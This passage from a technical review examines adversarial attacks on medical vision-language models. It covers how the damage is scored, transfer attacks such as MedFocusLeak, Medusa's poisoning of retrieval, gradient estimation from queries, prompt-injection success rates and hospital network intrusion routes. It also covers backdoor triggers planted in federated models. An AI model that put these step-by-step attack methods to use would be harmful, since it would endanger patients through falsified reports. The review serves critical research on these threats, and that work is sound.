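For a patient who has disease, CRIMSON adds up the credit for correct findings in the model's report, subtracts the weight of any invented ones and divides by the total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report. A finding of weight w with a significant error in one detail, such as the wrong side, receives a credit of w × w/(w + 0.5). If an urgent pneumothorax (weight 1) is the only finding, omitting it gives a score of 0 and placing it on the wrong side gives 0.67. Placing a lung nodule of weight 0.5 on the wrong side gives only 0.5, so the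 same mistake lowers the score less for the more urgent disease. An invented pneumothorax scores lower than a missed one, although missing it may be more dangerous. An average CRIMSON score is therefore a poor substitute for counting how many diseases an attack removed.

Leaving out normal findings can also cause harm. In an example from *RadMatch* (2026), which matches reports finding by finding, the statement "no pulmonary embolism" is critical because of the reason for the scan. An attack that deleted this statement would leave the doctor's question unanswered without changing the CRIMSON score.

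Baharoon and colleagues built a test of how well these measures agree with radiologists, using 30 cases in which radiologists had agreed on how to rank several reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L (another overlap score) 2. However, the test covers the principles CRIMSON was designed around, so its perfect result is less impressive than it looks. On an older set of 50 cases in which six radiologists had counted the errors, rank correlations with their counts were 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN.

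According to Ostmeier and colleagues, the six radiologists also disagreed among themselves, with any two differing by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report. An attack that changes one finding in a report has an effect about as large as this disagreement, so researchers who want to detect it need many reports or a direct check of whether that finding is still there.

### Language models as judges

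A language model that judges reports can make mistakes that would distort the results of an attack study. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) found that current judges detect real differences well but often treat harmless rewording as a serious error. If a perturbation changes only the wording of a VLM's report, such a judge may record a successful attack.

The number of errors in a report also affects how accurately LLM judges count them. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared judges with experts and found that most judges reported too many significant errors when the experts counted fewer than six, and too few when the experts counted more. When the researchers removed more than one finding from a report, every judge undercounted the omissions. An attack that hides several diseases could therefore look milder than it is.

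Automatic judges are worse at identifying the type of an error than at detecting it. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested the judge Jev on 131 constructed statements, many of them about negation, uncertainty or side, and it classified 125 correctly. But on 2,000 pairs of reports with planted errors, it often confused the categories. For errors of location, it assigned an average of 47% of its score to "false finding" and 34% to "location". If a judge like this is used to sort the damage from an attack into omissions, inventions and wrong sides, a human therefore needs to check the results.

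The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that LLM judges can report flaws that don't exist and that their verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions. A judge may also share weaknesses with a model from the same family, so a GPT model may miss an error in another GPT model's report.

Even a perfect judge's score depends on which report the attacked report is compared with. Comparison with the model's own report on the unaltered image measures change, while comparison with a radiologist's report measures error. These measures can disagree, since a perturbation might change a wrong report into a correct one.

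### Errors that were there before the attack

Medical VLMs make many mistakes on unaltered images, so an attack study has to subtract those mistakes. Lim and colleagues' emergency-department comparison provides a useful baseline. Three radiologists each rated all 478 cases, giving 1,434 ratings for each source of reports.

| Source of report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Acceptable as written or after minor changes | Contains information a single X-ray can't provide |
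|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

The last column shows what Lim and colleagues call hallucinations, such as a reference to an earlier scan that the model never received. An invented pneumothorax doesn't count as one, so the column's figures can't serve as a baseline for attacks that fabricate disease.

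AIRead's lead over the radiologists calls for some caution. Two of the study's authors are affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The study took place at one hospital, residents had written many of the radiologists' reports, and a national doctors' strike added to the workload of the specialists who wrote the later ones.

Lim and colleagues checked individual findings against same-day CT scans. Lingshu detected none of the nine pneumothoraces, so an attack that tried to make it omit them would appear to succeed every time without changing anything. MedGemma found 145 of the 202 pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) and reported effusions in 69 of the 276 patients who had none.

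Suppose an attack causes MedGemma to miss 121 of those 202 effusions, including the 57 it missed before. A paper could report that the model missed 60% of effusions under attack, that the miss rate rose by 32 percentage points, or that the attack hid 44% of the effusions the model had previously found. All three figures describe the same result, but only the last two separate the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary errors.

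Other baselines leave even less room to measure an attack's effect. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), an exploratory check of reports on 22 X-rays from an outside source found at least one major problem in 21 of them. If an attack counts as successful when the report contains a major error, it could change the result for only one of those reports. When *Beyond Fluency* tested whether models could detect disease at each level of the spine, their balanced accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

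Even better systems make errors that need to be counted. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers found missed findings in 18.5% of 8,580 assessments of AI reports and in 17.8% of an equal number of assessments of radiologists' reports.

An attack study needs more controls than a clean image. Adding random noise within the same budget shows whether any disturbance of that size would have caused the error. Having the model report on the unaltered image a second time shows how much its output varies by chance. Such variation accounted for a sizeable part of the caption changes in Kim and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-VL.

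### Why success rates can't be ranked

An attack success rate depends heavily on what a study counts as success. In a hypothetical attack on 100 X-rays, each showing a pneumothorax that the model had reported correctly, 90 of the new reports have different wording, 40 contain a new clinically significant error, 12 no longer mention the pneumothorax, and 5 of those 12 are otherwise accurate and plausible. The success rate could be 90%, 40%, 12% or 5%.

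Published studies differ just as much in what they measure. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of about 90%, counting an attack as successful only if the model produced a chosen sentence. Kim and colleagues report 95.3% on LLaVA-1.5, but they counted any caption that differed enough from the original. *Grounding-Driven Attack* reports a 61% success rate against GPT-4.1 on chest X-rays and counts any wrong diagnosis, so confusing one lung disease with another counts as much as calling a sick patient healthy. The main score in *When Background Matters* is not a success rate alone, because it also includes how faithful the altered image is to the original.

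Even with a shared definition, the attack success rate does not measure how much the image was changed. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on classifiers using four medical image datasets and concluded that the success rate alone is inadequate. They recommend also reporting the perturbation's strength, the image's visual quality and how well the attack transfers between models. For written reports, researchers would also need to state how many findings the model described correctly before the attack, and how many of those it then left out or got wrong.

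## Attacks without access to the target model

A black-box attacker can either craft a perturbation on public surrogate models and transfer it to the target, or query the target with many altered images. Both methods have worked on medical VLMs, though transfer is much less reliable than an attack with full access to the target.

### Why a perturbation can transfer

Encoders from different developers respond partly to the same features because they learn from similar image-text pairs. A perturbation that moves one encoder's embedding can therefore move another's in a related direction. The overlap is incomplete, as Mei and colleagues found when a perturbation computed on Qwen-VL's encoder alone had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

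In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values and a budget of 2/255, an attacker who knew the sign of every weight could shift the feature by 11.8, while random noise shifted it by about 0.03. Now suppose that the surrogate's signs only partly overlap with the target's. The weight on each pixel value has a typical sign, and every encoder, including the target, has this sign with a probability of 70%. A perturbation computed on one surrogate then matches the target at 58% of the pixel values (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The other 42% shift the feature the wrong way, so the net shift is 16% of the maximum, or about 1.9, which is still about 60 times the effect of random noise.

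Using several surrogates at once, called an ensemble, improves the match. If the attacker takes the sign that at least two of three surrogates share, the shift rises to 23% of the maximum, or about 2.7. The peculiarities of single encoders tend to cancel out, while the features they share add up. Even with unlimited surrogates, the shift in this example can't exceed 40% of the maximum, because the target has peculiarities that no surrogate reveals.

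Random crops work on a similar principle. CLIP encoders come in versions that cut the picture into patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and many VLMs resize an image before encoding it. A pattern that depends on the exact position of one encoder's patch boundaries is therefore unlikely to survive on another model. To avoid such patterns, the attacker cuts a random piece out of the image at each step, enlarges it to the encoder's input size and computes the gradient on that. Over hundreds of steps, only changes that work at many positions and sizes build up. With both techniques, the targeted objective becomes:

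minimise the average of −cos( E(c(x + δ)), E(c(x_target)) ) over surrogates E and random crops c

### MedFocusLeak: hiding the changes in the background

*When Background Matters*, presented in 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, applies this approach to medical images. Its attack, MedFocusLeak, leaves the part of the image that shows the disease untouched and changes only the background. It works as follows:

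1. GPT-4 edits the correct findings, replacing a few words to make them misleading, such as "left" with "right" or "mild" with "moderate".
2. The attack writes the false text on a blank white picture, then adjusts the picture's pixels and the words in turn. The result is the target image.
3. MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, marks the main diagnostic region. The attack selects the ten largest square areas outside it.
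4. PGD changes the pixels in those squares for 300 steps, within a budget of 16/255. Each step pulls the embeddings of random crops towards those of the target image.
5. An additional loss draws the model's attention from the diagnostic region to the altered squares.

The surrogates are four CLIP encoders. Three are from OpenAI, with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, and the fourth is a larger encoder from the non-profit LAION.

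The attention loss compares the total attention given to the two parts of the image:

attention loss = log( attention to diagnostic region ) − log( attention to background )

The loss is 0.85 if 70% of the attention goes to the diagnostic region and 30% to the background, and −0.85 if the perturbation reverses these shares. Lowering the loss should help the attack because altering the background has little effect on a model that ignores it. The paper takes the attention values from a layer that combines image and text, but CLIP processes images and text separately and has no such layer, so it is unclear which model the values came from.

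The paper's conclusion describes MedFocusLeak as changing both the image and the text given to the model, but according to the evaluation protocol, each model received the same prompt before and after the attack. The text edits therefore seem to affect the results mainly through the target image.

### How well MedFocusLeak transferred

The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans, skin images, mammograms and ultrasound images. They compared it with five older transfer attacks designed for everyday photographs. GPT-4 read each model's text before and after the attack and scored the change from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for chest X-rays.

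| Target model | Type | MedFocusLeak | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical, open | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| InternVL-8B | General, open | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, closed | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, open | 0.38 | 0.34 |

These numbers are scores from GPT-4, not success rates. GPT-4 was instructed to give 0.9 to 1 for a plausible change to a critical detail, 0.4 to 0.6 for a minor or ambiguous change, 0.2 to 0.3 for a report whose clinical meaning hasn't changed, and close to 0 for one that names the wrong type of scan. GPT-5's average of 0.46 should therefore be compared with 0.2 to 0.3, the score for an attack that does nothing. That average could mean that the attack badly misled GPT-5 on some X-rays and failed on the rest, or that most of the changes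 were ambiguous.

The changes can be serious. In one example, a model's report on a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a completely normal scan. In another, the description of a skin lesion changed from one possibly arising from pigment cells to a suspected malignant melanoma. The average score doesn't measure how common such changes were.

The results also varied by image type. BioMedLlama-Vision scored 0.93 on MRI scans but only 0.29 on mammograms. The researchers suggest that models designed to reason before answering, such as MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are inherently more resistant. But these models also differ from the others in their encoders and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

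In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, the models had to choose a diagnosis, and any wrong choice counted as a successful attack. MedFocusLeak's success rate on BioMedLlama-Vision was above 90%. That rate would include X-rays the model misclassified even without the attack, unless the researchers removed them first.

### What each part of the attack contributed

The researchers repeated the attack with one surrogate missing at a time. The scores below cover all types of images.

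| Surrogates used | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Without OpenAI's 14-pixel encoder | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Without OpenAI's 16-pixel encoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Without OpenAI's 32-pixel encoder | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Without LAION's encoder | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Removing one encoder weakened the attack far more than the simple example above would suggest. That example assumes that all surrogates resemble the target equally, but LAION's encoder may have resembled the targets more than the other encoders did.

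The lowest scores are also hard to interpret. Under the instructions given to GPT-4, an attack that had no effect on Gemini's reports should have scored 0.2 to 0.3, but one scored 0.04. Either the reports named the wrong type of scan or added unrelated findings, or GPT-4 did not follow the scale it was given. The same problem affects FOA-Attack, one of the older attacks, which scored 0.08 against GPT-5 on chest X-rays.

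Removing the attention loss lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.55 on Qwen, from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini and from 0.39 to 0.30 on MedVLM-R1. Qwen's score also fell when the researchers optimised only the image (0.47) or only the text (0.62) instead of both together.

The perturbation budget mattered as well:

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
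| 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

At 4/255, the scores for Gemini and MedVLM-R1 were close to what an unchanged report should receive. VEAttack, which had access to the target's encoder, almost destroyed LLaVA's captions at 2/255. The tasks and scoring differ, but the contrast suggests that attackers without access need to change the image much more.

### Is a change of 16/255 invisible?

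*When Background Matters* calls its perturbations imperceptible and says that they can deceive human experts. However, MedFocusLeak puts all its changes in the background of a scan, which is often smooth, and changes in a smooth area are easy to see if the attack uses its whole budget. By the SSIM formula given earlier, random changes of 16 grey steps reduce the similarity of a smooth area to 0.23, compared with 0.54 for 8 steps.

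The paper's main evidence that the changes are invisible is an average similarity of 0.85 between the embeddings of the original and altered images, computed with MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. This score can't show whether a person would notice the change. The paper reports the same 0.85 for every type of image, from mammograms to photographs of skin, so the researchers may have computed one overall average and used it throughout.

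Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, used scales from 1 to 5 to rate 30 images of each type for each of three attacks.

| Rating | MedFocusLeak | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the text | 3.94 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Image quality | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Overall success | 3.75 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

On the image quality scale, 5 means indistinguishable from the original and 3 means noticeably perturbed but still interpretable. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5, which is closer to "noticeable". The interns' ratings agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). They support the claim that MedFocusLeak does less visible damage than the two older attacks, but contradict the claim that it is invisible.

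Leaving the diagnostic region untouched helps the attacker because a radiologist who looks only at the tumour or the lung sees the original pixels. But the method depends on MedSAM outlining the right region, and a second finding elsewhere in the image could fall within the area the attack treats as background. The researchers also expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides, where tissue often fills the frame and leaves little background to alter.

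### A discrepancy in the reported gains

The paper also exaggerates MedFocusLeak's lead over the older attacks on closed models. It measures this lead with a combined score, the attack score multiplied by the embedding similarity. (An appendix defines the combined score as a geometric mean instead, which would give higher numbers than those in the main results.)

For GPT-5, the text gives the best older attack a combined score of 0.225, which would make MedFocusLeak's 0.408 nearly double. But the main results table lists an older attack, AttackVLM, at 0.330, which reduces the gain to about 24%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the text gives the best older score as 0.274, but the table lists AnyAttack at 0.320, which reduces the gain from 49% to about 28%. MedFocusLeak still scores higher than the older attacks on both models, and the paper reports that it also kept its lead over M-Attack when simple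 defences processed the images first.

### GPT-5, Claude and MedGemma on 18 cases

*Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) compared attacks on the medical model MedGemma with and without access to it. The study used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. With full access to MedGemma, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Perturbations computed on three public surrogates (OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP) succeeded on MedGemma only 37% of the time.

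The researchers also tested the transferred perturbations on three closed models. The table includes a 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, for each rate that corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 18.

| Target | Success by transfer | Cases, if each counts once | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 8 of 18 | 25% to 66% |
| MedGemma | 37% | No whole number fits | – |
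| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 3 of 18 | 6% to 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 1 of 18 | 1% to 26% |

MedGemma's rate falls between 33% (six successes out of 18) and 39% (seven), so the researchers must have counted differently, at least for that model. All four rates fit 54 attempts, which could mean three per image, perhaps one for each surrogate. If those attempts were independent, the interval for GPT-5 would narrow to between 32% and 58%. But attempts on the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

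The difference between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet is probably real, but the one between GPT-5 and MedGemma could easily be due to chance. The published abstract doesn't give the perturbation budget or define success, so readers can't tell whether a successful attack meant a missed cancer or a less serious change.

The 37% for MedGemma probably understates what an attacker could do without the whole model. None of the three surrogates was MedGemma's own encoder, which anyone can download as MedSigLIP. Using it as the surrogate would make the attack grey-box and remove most of the uncertainty about transfer.

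Models that resisted one kind of attack didn't necessarily resist another. When Shiroshima and Takemoto inserted malicious instructions into the prompt or the image, the attacks succeeded 38% of the time against MedGemma, 48% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable of the four to inserted instructions but the second most resistant to transferred noise.

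OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three closed models, and Google has released MedGemma 1.5. The 2025 results may not apply to the newer models, because any change to the encoder, the way images are resized or the training of the language model can affect transfer. But Google kept the old encoder in MedGemma 1.5, so a perturbation that shifts the old model's embeddings should also shift the new one's if the software prepares the image the same way. The retrained language model might still respond differently.

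### Misleading a system that looks up similar cases

Some medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a library of earlier reports before writing a new one. A separate model, the retriever, converts the X-ray into an embedding and finds the reports whose text embeddings are most similar to it. The system then gives these reports to the VLM with the image. Retrieval is meant to base the new report on real medical knowledge, but it also gives attackers a second encoder to attack.

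Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, designed a perturbation that makes the retriever choose the wrong reports. The attacker picks several false reports, for example about pneumonia, and pulls the embedding of a normal X-ray towards them and away from the correct report. Let v be the embedding of the altered X-ray, r the embedding of the correct report, and w₁, w₂, … the embeddings of the false ones. The loss is:

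L = −log( W / (W + C) )

where W = exp( cos(v, w₁)/τ ) + exp( cos(v, w₂)/τ ) + … and C = exp( cos(v, r)/τ )

The fraction W/(W + C) is close to 1 when the X-ray is much more similar to the false reports than to the correct one, so lowering the loss moves the image in that direction. The constant τ ("tau"), set to 0.07, amplifies small differences in similarity. If there is only one false report, with a similarity of 0.30 to the X-ray, and the correct report has a similarity of 0.40, the fraction is about 0.19. If the perturbation swaps the two similarities, a shift of only 0.1 in each, the fraction rises to 0.81 and the retriever ranks the false report first.

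The attacker doesn't have the hospital's retriever, so Shang and colleagues computed the loss on surrogate models. These were medical image-text models with different designs from the targets, plus a general-purpose CLIP encoder. They added a penalty that grows as the surrogates' gradients differ more, which favours changes that affect all the surrogates in the same way. During optimisation, they held back some surrogates, then refined the perturbation on those to keep it from overfitting to the others.

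### What Medusa achieved

The main test used 100 chest X-rays that the system had classified as normal, so it measured only whether the attack could make the system falsely report a disease. For the pneumonia task, the library contained 1,000 reports of pneumonia and 1,000 normal reports, and the retriever selected five for each X-ray. The attack succeeded if DeepSeek, a language model, classified the generated report as a pneumonia report. In a separate check, DeepSeek's classifications matched the majority view of three medically trained annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports.

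The table shows success rates at 8/255 for two VLMs and three retrievers. ENS and SVRE are older ensemble attacks that the researchers adapted to this task.

| VLM and retriever | ENS | SVRE | Medusa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med with MONET | 2% | 2% | 63% |
| LLaVA-Med with BiomedCLIP | 31% | 27% | 66% |
| LLaVA-Med with PMC-CLIP | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| LLaVA with MONET | 2% | 5% | 62% |
| LLaVA with BiomedCLIP | 26% | 24% | 57% |
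| LLaVA with PMC-CLIP | 84% | 90% | 90% |

With 100 images, the 95% interval for a rate of 63% is about 53% to 72%. Medusa's advantage with MONET is therefore far too large to be due to chance, and its gain with BiomedCLIP is also clear.

The PMC-CLIP results provide little evidence about Medusa. Both older attacks already succeeded at least 95% of the time on LLaVA-Med at 2/255, so PMC-CLIP may return pneumonia reports after almost any change to the image. A test with random noise would show whether the attack needed a computed perturbation.

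The same control would help to interpret the results with BiomedCLIP. For LLaVA-Med, the success rate of ENS stayed between 26% and 31% whether the budget was 2/255 or 32/255, although an attack normally becomes stronger as its budget grows. The system may wrongly report pneumonia in about that share of slightly altered X-rays, whatever the alteration. If so, Medusa's perturbations were responsible for changing the output on less than half of the test images.

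Medusa's success generally increased with the budget. For LLaVA-Med with MONET, it was 14% at 2/255, 35% at 4/255 and 87% at 32/255, with a slight dip between 8/255 and 16/255. The paper's headline claim of over 90% average success holds only at the largest budget, 32/255, and a change of 32 grey steps would often be visible. At that budget, Medusa's average over the three retrievers was 93% for LLaVA-Med on the pneumonia task, but 82% for LLaVA. On a similar task about pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), it was 83% for both VLMs.

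The gains from individual techniques were smaller than MedFocusLeak's. At 8/255, removing the penalty for disagreement between surrogates lowered the success rate for LLaVA-Med from 63% to 58% with MONET and from 66% to 59% with BiomedCLIP. Removing the general-purpose CLIP encoder lowered it by only one point with MONET and three with BiomedCLIP. With 100 images, differences of this size may be noise, although all six combinations of VLM and retriever changed in the same direction.

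In principle, an attack of this kind can work even if the VLM's own encoder resists the perturbation, because the false information reaches the language model as ordinary text. The resulting report is likely to be fluent, since it draws on real reports about other patients. However, the attack might be harder in a hospital, because half the reports in the test library described the target disease. A real archive would cover many other conditions, and reports on any of them could take the five places instead of pneumonia reports.

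An attacker who can add cases to the library can mislead the model without altering the patient's image. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, inserted false pairs of images and reports into the library. Their strongest attack combined false text, synthetic X-rays and pairs in which the image contradicted the report. It lowered LLaVA-Med's F1 score on questions about one set of chest X-rays from 58.0 to 47.1. Adding only synthetic images did not lower the score, which was 59.1. Unlike Medusa, which needs control only over the patient's image, this attack requires a way to change the library.

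### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker can also work without surrogates if the target returns confidence scores for its answers. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the image and records the score of the correct answer, then subtracts the same pattern from the original image and records the score again. If the score is 0.615 with the pattern added and 0.627 with it subtracted, adding the pattern makes the correct answer less likely. The difference between the two scores also shows how steeply the score changes in that direction.

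By repeating this with many patterns, the attacker can estimate the gradient:

estimated gradient = average of [ S(x + h·u) − S(x − h·u) ] / (2h) × u over all patterns u

Here S is the score, u is a random pattern and h is a small number that sets its strength. Comparing two opposite changes is more accurate than comparing one change with the original image, because errors caused by the curvature of the score largely cancel out. If the target accepts only ordinary image files, the strength can't be arbitrarily small, because rounding the pixel values removes any change of less than half a grey step.

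The attacker then runs PGD with this estimated gradient. Researchers call the method zero-order optimisation because it uses only the values of the score.

Measuring the slope for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image would take two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for a single step. Attackers can reduce this number by testing only low-frequency patterns, which change slowly across the image, like soft shading. Using only the 16 × 16 lowest-frequency patterns in each of the three colour channels leaves 768 directions, which take 1,536 queries to measure.

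Searching only low frequencies discards the part of the gradient that lies in fine detail. With 100 pairs of queries, an attacker who searches all 150,528 directions captures on average 0.07% of the gradient's squared size, while one who searches only the 768 low-frequency directions captures on average 13% of the squared size of the gradient's low-frequency part. The restricted search is therefore more efficient as long as the low frequencies contain more than about 0.5% of the gradient's squared size (768 divided by 150,528). Low-frequency patterns also survive resizing better than fine detail, so they are more likely to reach the encoder intact.

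### Query attacks on MedGemma

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (ICML 2026) tested this method on the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and on Qwen3-VL 4B, a general-purpose model. The models answered difficult multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedXpertQA dataset, with images that included radiology scans, pathology slides and electrocardiograms. The attack changed more than 40% of the models' correct answers to wrong ones.

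MedGemma's weights are public, so the researchers only simulated the lack of access. Someone attacking an unmodified copy of MedGemma would have no reason to use queries. The result is more relevant to a private model whose provider lets users see its scores.

The attack was consistently more effective when it could change colours than when it could change only brightness. Three independent colour channels give the attacker more directions in which to change the image. This suggests that a greyscale X-ray may be harder to attack than a colour photograph of a pathology slide. The earlier estimate, that copying one brightness value into three channels roughly halves the shift, is consistent with this.

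The method needs the probabilities or related scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens, but many chat interfaces show only the finished text. Without these scores, the attacker cannot distinguish a pattern that nearly changes the answer from one that has no effect, so each query reveals much less.

The study also didn't test free-text reports. In a multiple-choice question, a single token such as "B" gives the answer, and the attacker can track its probability from one query to the next. A report contains many tokens, and even if "pneumothorax" has a low probability at one position, the model may still generate it later or describe the condition in other words. To force a particular false report, the attacker would need the probability of each of its tokens, given all the tokens before it. A service that returns scores only for the text it generates doesn't provide these probabilities.

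## Who could carry out such an attack, and whether it is a realistic threat

The argument that these attacks endanger patients has five premises, and all five must hold for the same scan:

1. Someone has a motive to make the model's text wrong.
2. That person can alter the image before the model reads it.
3. The attacker knows enough about the vision encoder to compute a perturbation.
4. The perturbation survives the software between the attacker and the model.
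5. Nobody corrects the wrong text before it affects the patient.

A doctor who sends photographs to an insurer may have a financial motive and already controls the images, while an outsider who wants to harm one patient first has to get into a hospital's network.

### Motives

Money is the best-documented motive. According to *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods*, the US National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association estimates that fraud makes up 3% of the country's health costs, or more than $100 billion in 2019, and some estimates go as high as 10%. One common method is upcoding, in which a doctor or hospital bills for a more expensive diagnosis or treatment than the patient received.

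In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would start to require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying. In one of their examples, an insurer uses software to check from skin photographs that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist adds noise to the photographs so that the software always classifies surgery as necessary. The dermatologist also chooses borderline moles, which makes it hard for a human reviewer to say that the software was wrong. In another example, a company testing a cancer drug alters chest scans so that the software measures a better response. Insurers could cheat too, by adding noise to images of mild diabetic eye disease to avoid paying for surgery.

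All of these examples are hypothetical, and in them a classifier decides about payment or drug approval. *Jekyll* (2021) also suggests that insurers may automate how they check diagnoses. A VLM that writes reports would attract this kind of fraud only if an insurer or a drug trial relied on its text. Fraud is also possible without adversarial noise. Finlayson and colleagues based their hypothetical dermatologist on a real one in Florida, who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

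*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists other possible motives for altering scans, including revenge, terrorism and politics. For example, an attacker might add a tumour to a political candidate's CT scan to make them withdraw from an election. Adversarial noise is poorly suited to this, because a radiologist who looked at the scan would see healthy lungs. It is better suited to the paper's ransom example, in which the attacker alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. Even then, the threat would only work on a hospital that relied heavily on its AI.

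### Getting access to the image

Mirsky and colleagues tested the second premise in a working hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that carries images to the archive. They hid it under a floor panel. Installing it took 30 seconds. They could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

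The researchers scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept scans. The scanner's workstation sent the images over the network twice, once without encryption and once using an encryption protocol, but the contents were readable both times. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The researchers learned that hospitals don't commonly encrypt this internal traffic, partly because older equipment can't handle it.

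This happened at one hospital seven years ago, and the team had to enter the building. More recent studies have looked for servers that anyone can reach over the internet and that use DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, found 3,806 of them after more than six months of scanning. Yazdanmehr states that fewer than 1% had effective access controls, but the smallest of the three categories in the presentation contains 128 servers, or 3.4%. Either way, most had weak controls or none.

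Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, counted 3,627 servers in November and December 2025. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, although others may have used encryption on a different port. Almost all (99.56%) accepted connections addressed to a default name, which suggests that they didn't check who was connecting. Huq and Alves relied on records from a search engine for internet-connected devices and didn't probe the servers themselves. They work for a company that sells protection against such attacks. The two counts used different methods, so they can't show whether the problem has shrunk. Imaging Technology News' *European Cybersecurity Firm Finds 1+ Million Healthcare Devices, Systems Exposed Online* (2025) reports a much larger number, but that number covers more than 70 types of device and system, including blood-test equipment.

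Exposed servers mostly raise concerns about privacy, but some also let an attacker change what doctors see. Yazdanmehr showed how an attacker could download a patient's series of images, create a new image with matching identification numbers and send it back to the server. Hospital staff who opened the series would then see the extra image among the real ones.

An exposed archive still doesn't guarantee access to what the AI reads. If the AI processes each scan as soon as it arrives, an attacker who alters the stored copy later is too late to affect the AI's output. A device like the one Mirsky and colleagues used avoids this problem because it sits between the scanner and the archive, but someone has to install it. An insider may have an easier route. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to internal threats.

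### Knowing the encoder and reaching it intact

The third premise is easiest to defend for systems built on open models such as MedGemma, whose encoder anyone can download. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that developers of medical classifiers tend to start from the same few public networks. When the researchers developed an attack on a separately trained copy of the same architecture and then applied it to the target model, the target's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin images.

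Attackers know much less about a commercial product with a private or retrained encoder. Attacks developed on another model are then unreliable against it, as Shiroshima and Takemoto found with MedGemma. If an attack fails, a fraudster can try again with another image, but someone targeting a single patient may get only one chance.

Hospitals that train a model together give attackers another way to obtain it. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and shares the updated weights but not the images. An intruder in one hospital's computers can therefore get white-box access to the shared model. In *Secure yet fragile* (2026), Fime, Samiha and colleagues simulated this with five participants and a CLIP-based classifier. When the participants combined their weights by simple averaging, a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 cut accuracy on bowel tissue images from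 84.7% to 37.8%.

The intruder can also corrupt the shared model during training so that it misclassifies images containing a hidden trigger. With simple averaging, the trigger worked on 99.9% of the tissue images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 18.7%, which the hospitals would probably notice. With FedProx, which keeps each hospital's copy close to the shared model, the trigger worked only about half the time, but the attack was harder to notice because accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 76%. Fime and colleagues tested only classification, so their results don't show how the attack would affect a written report.

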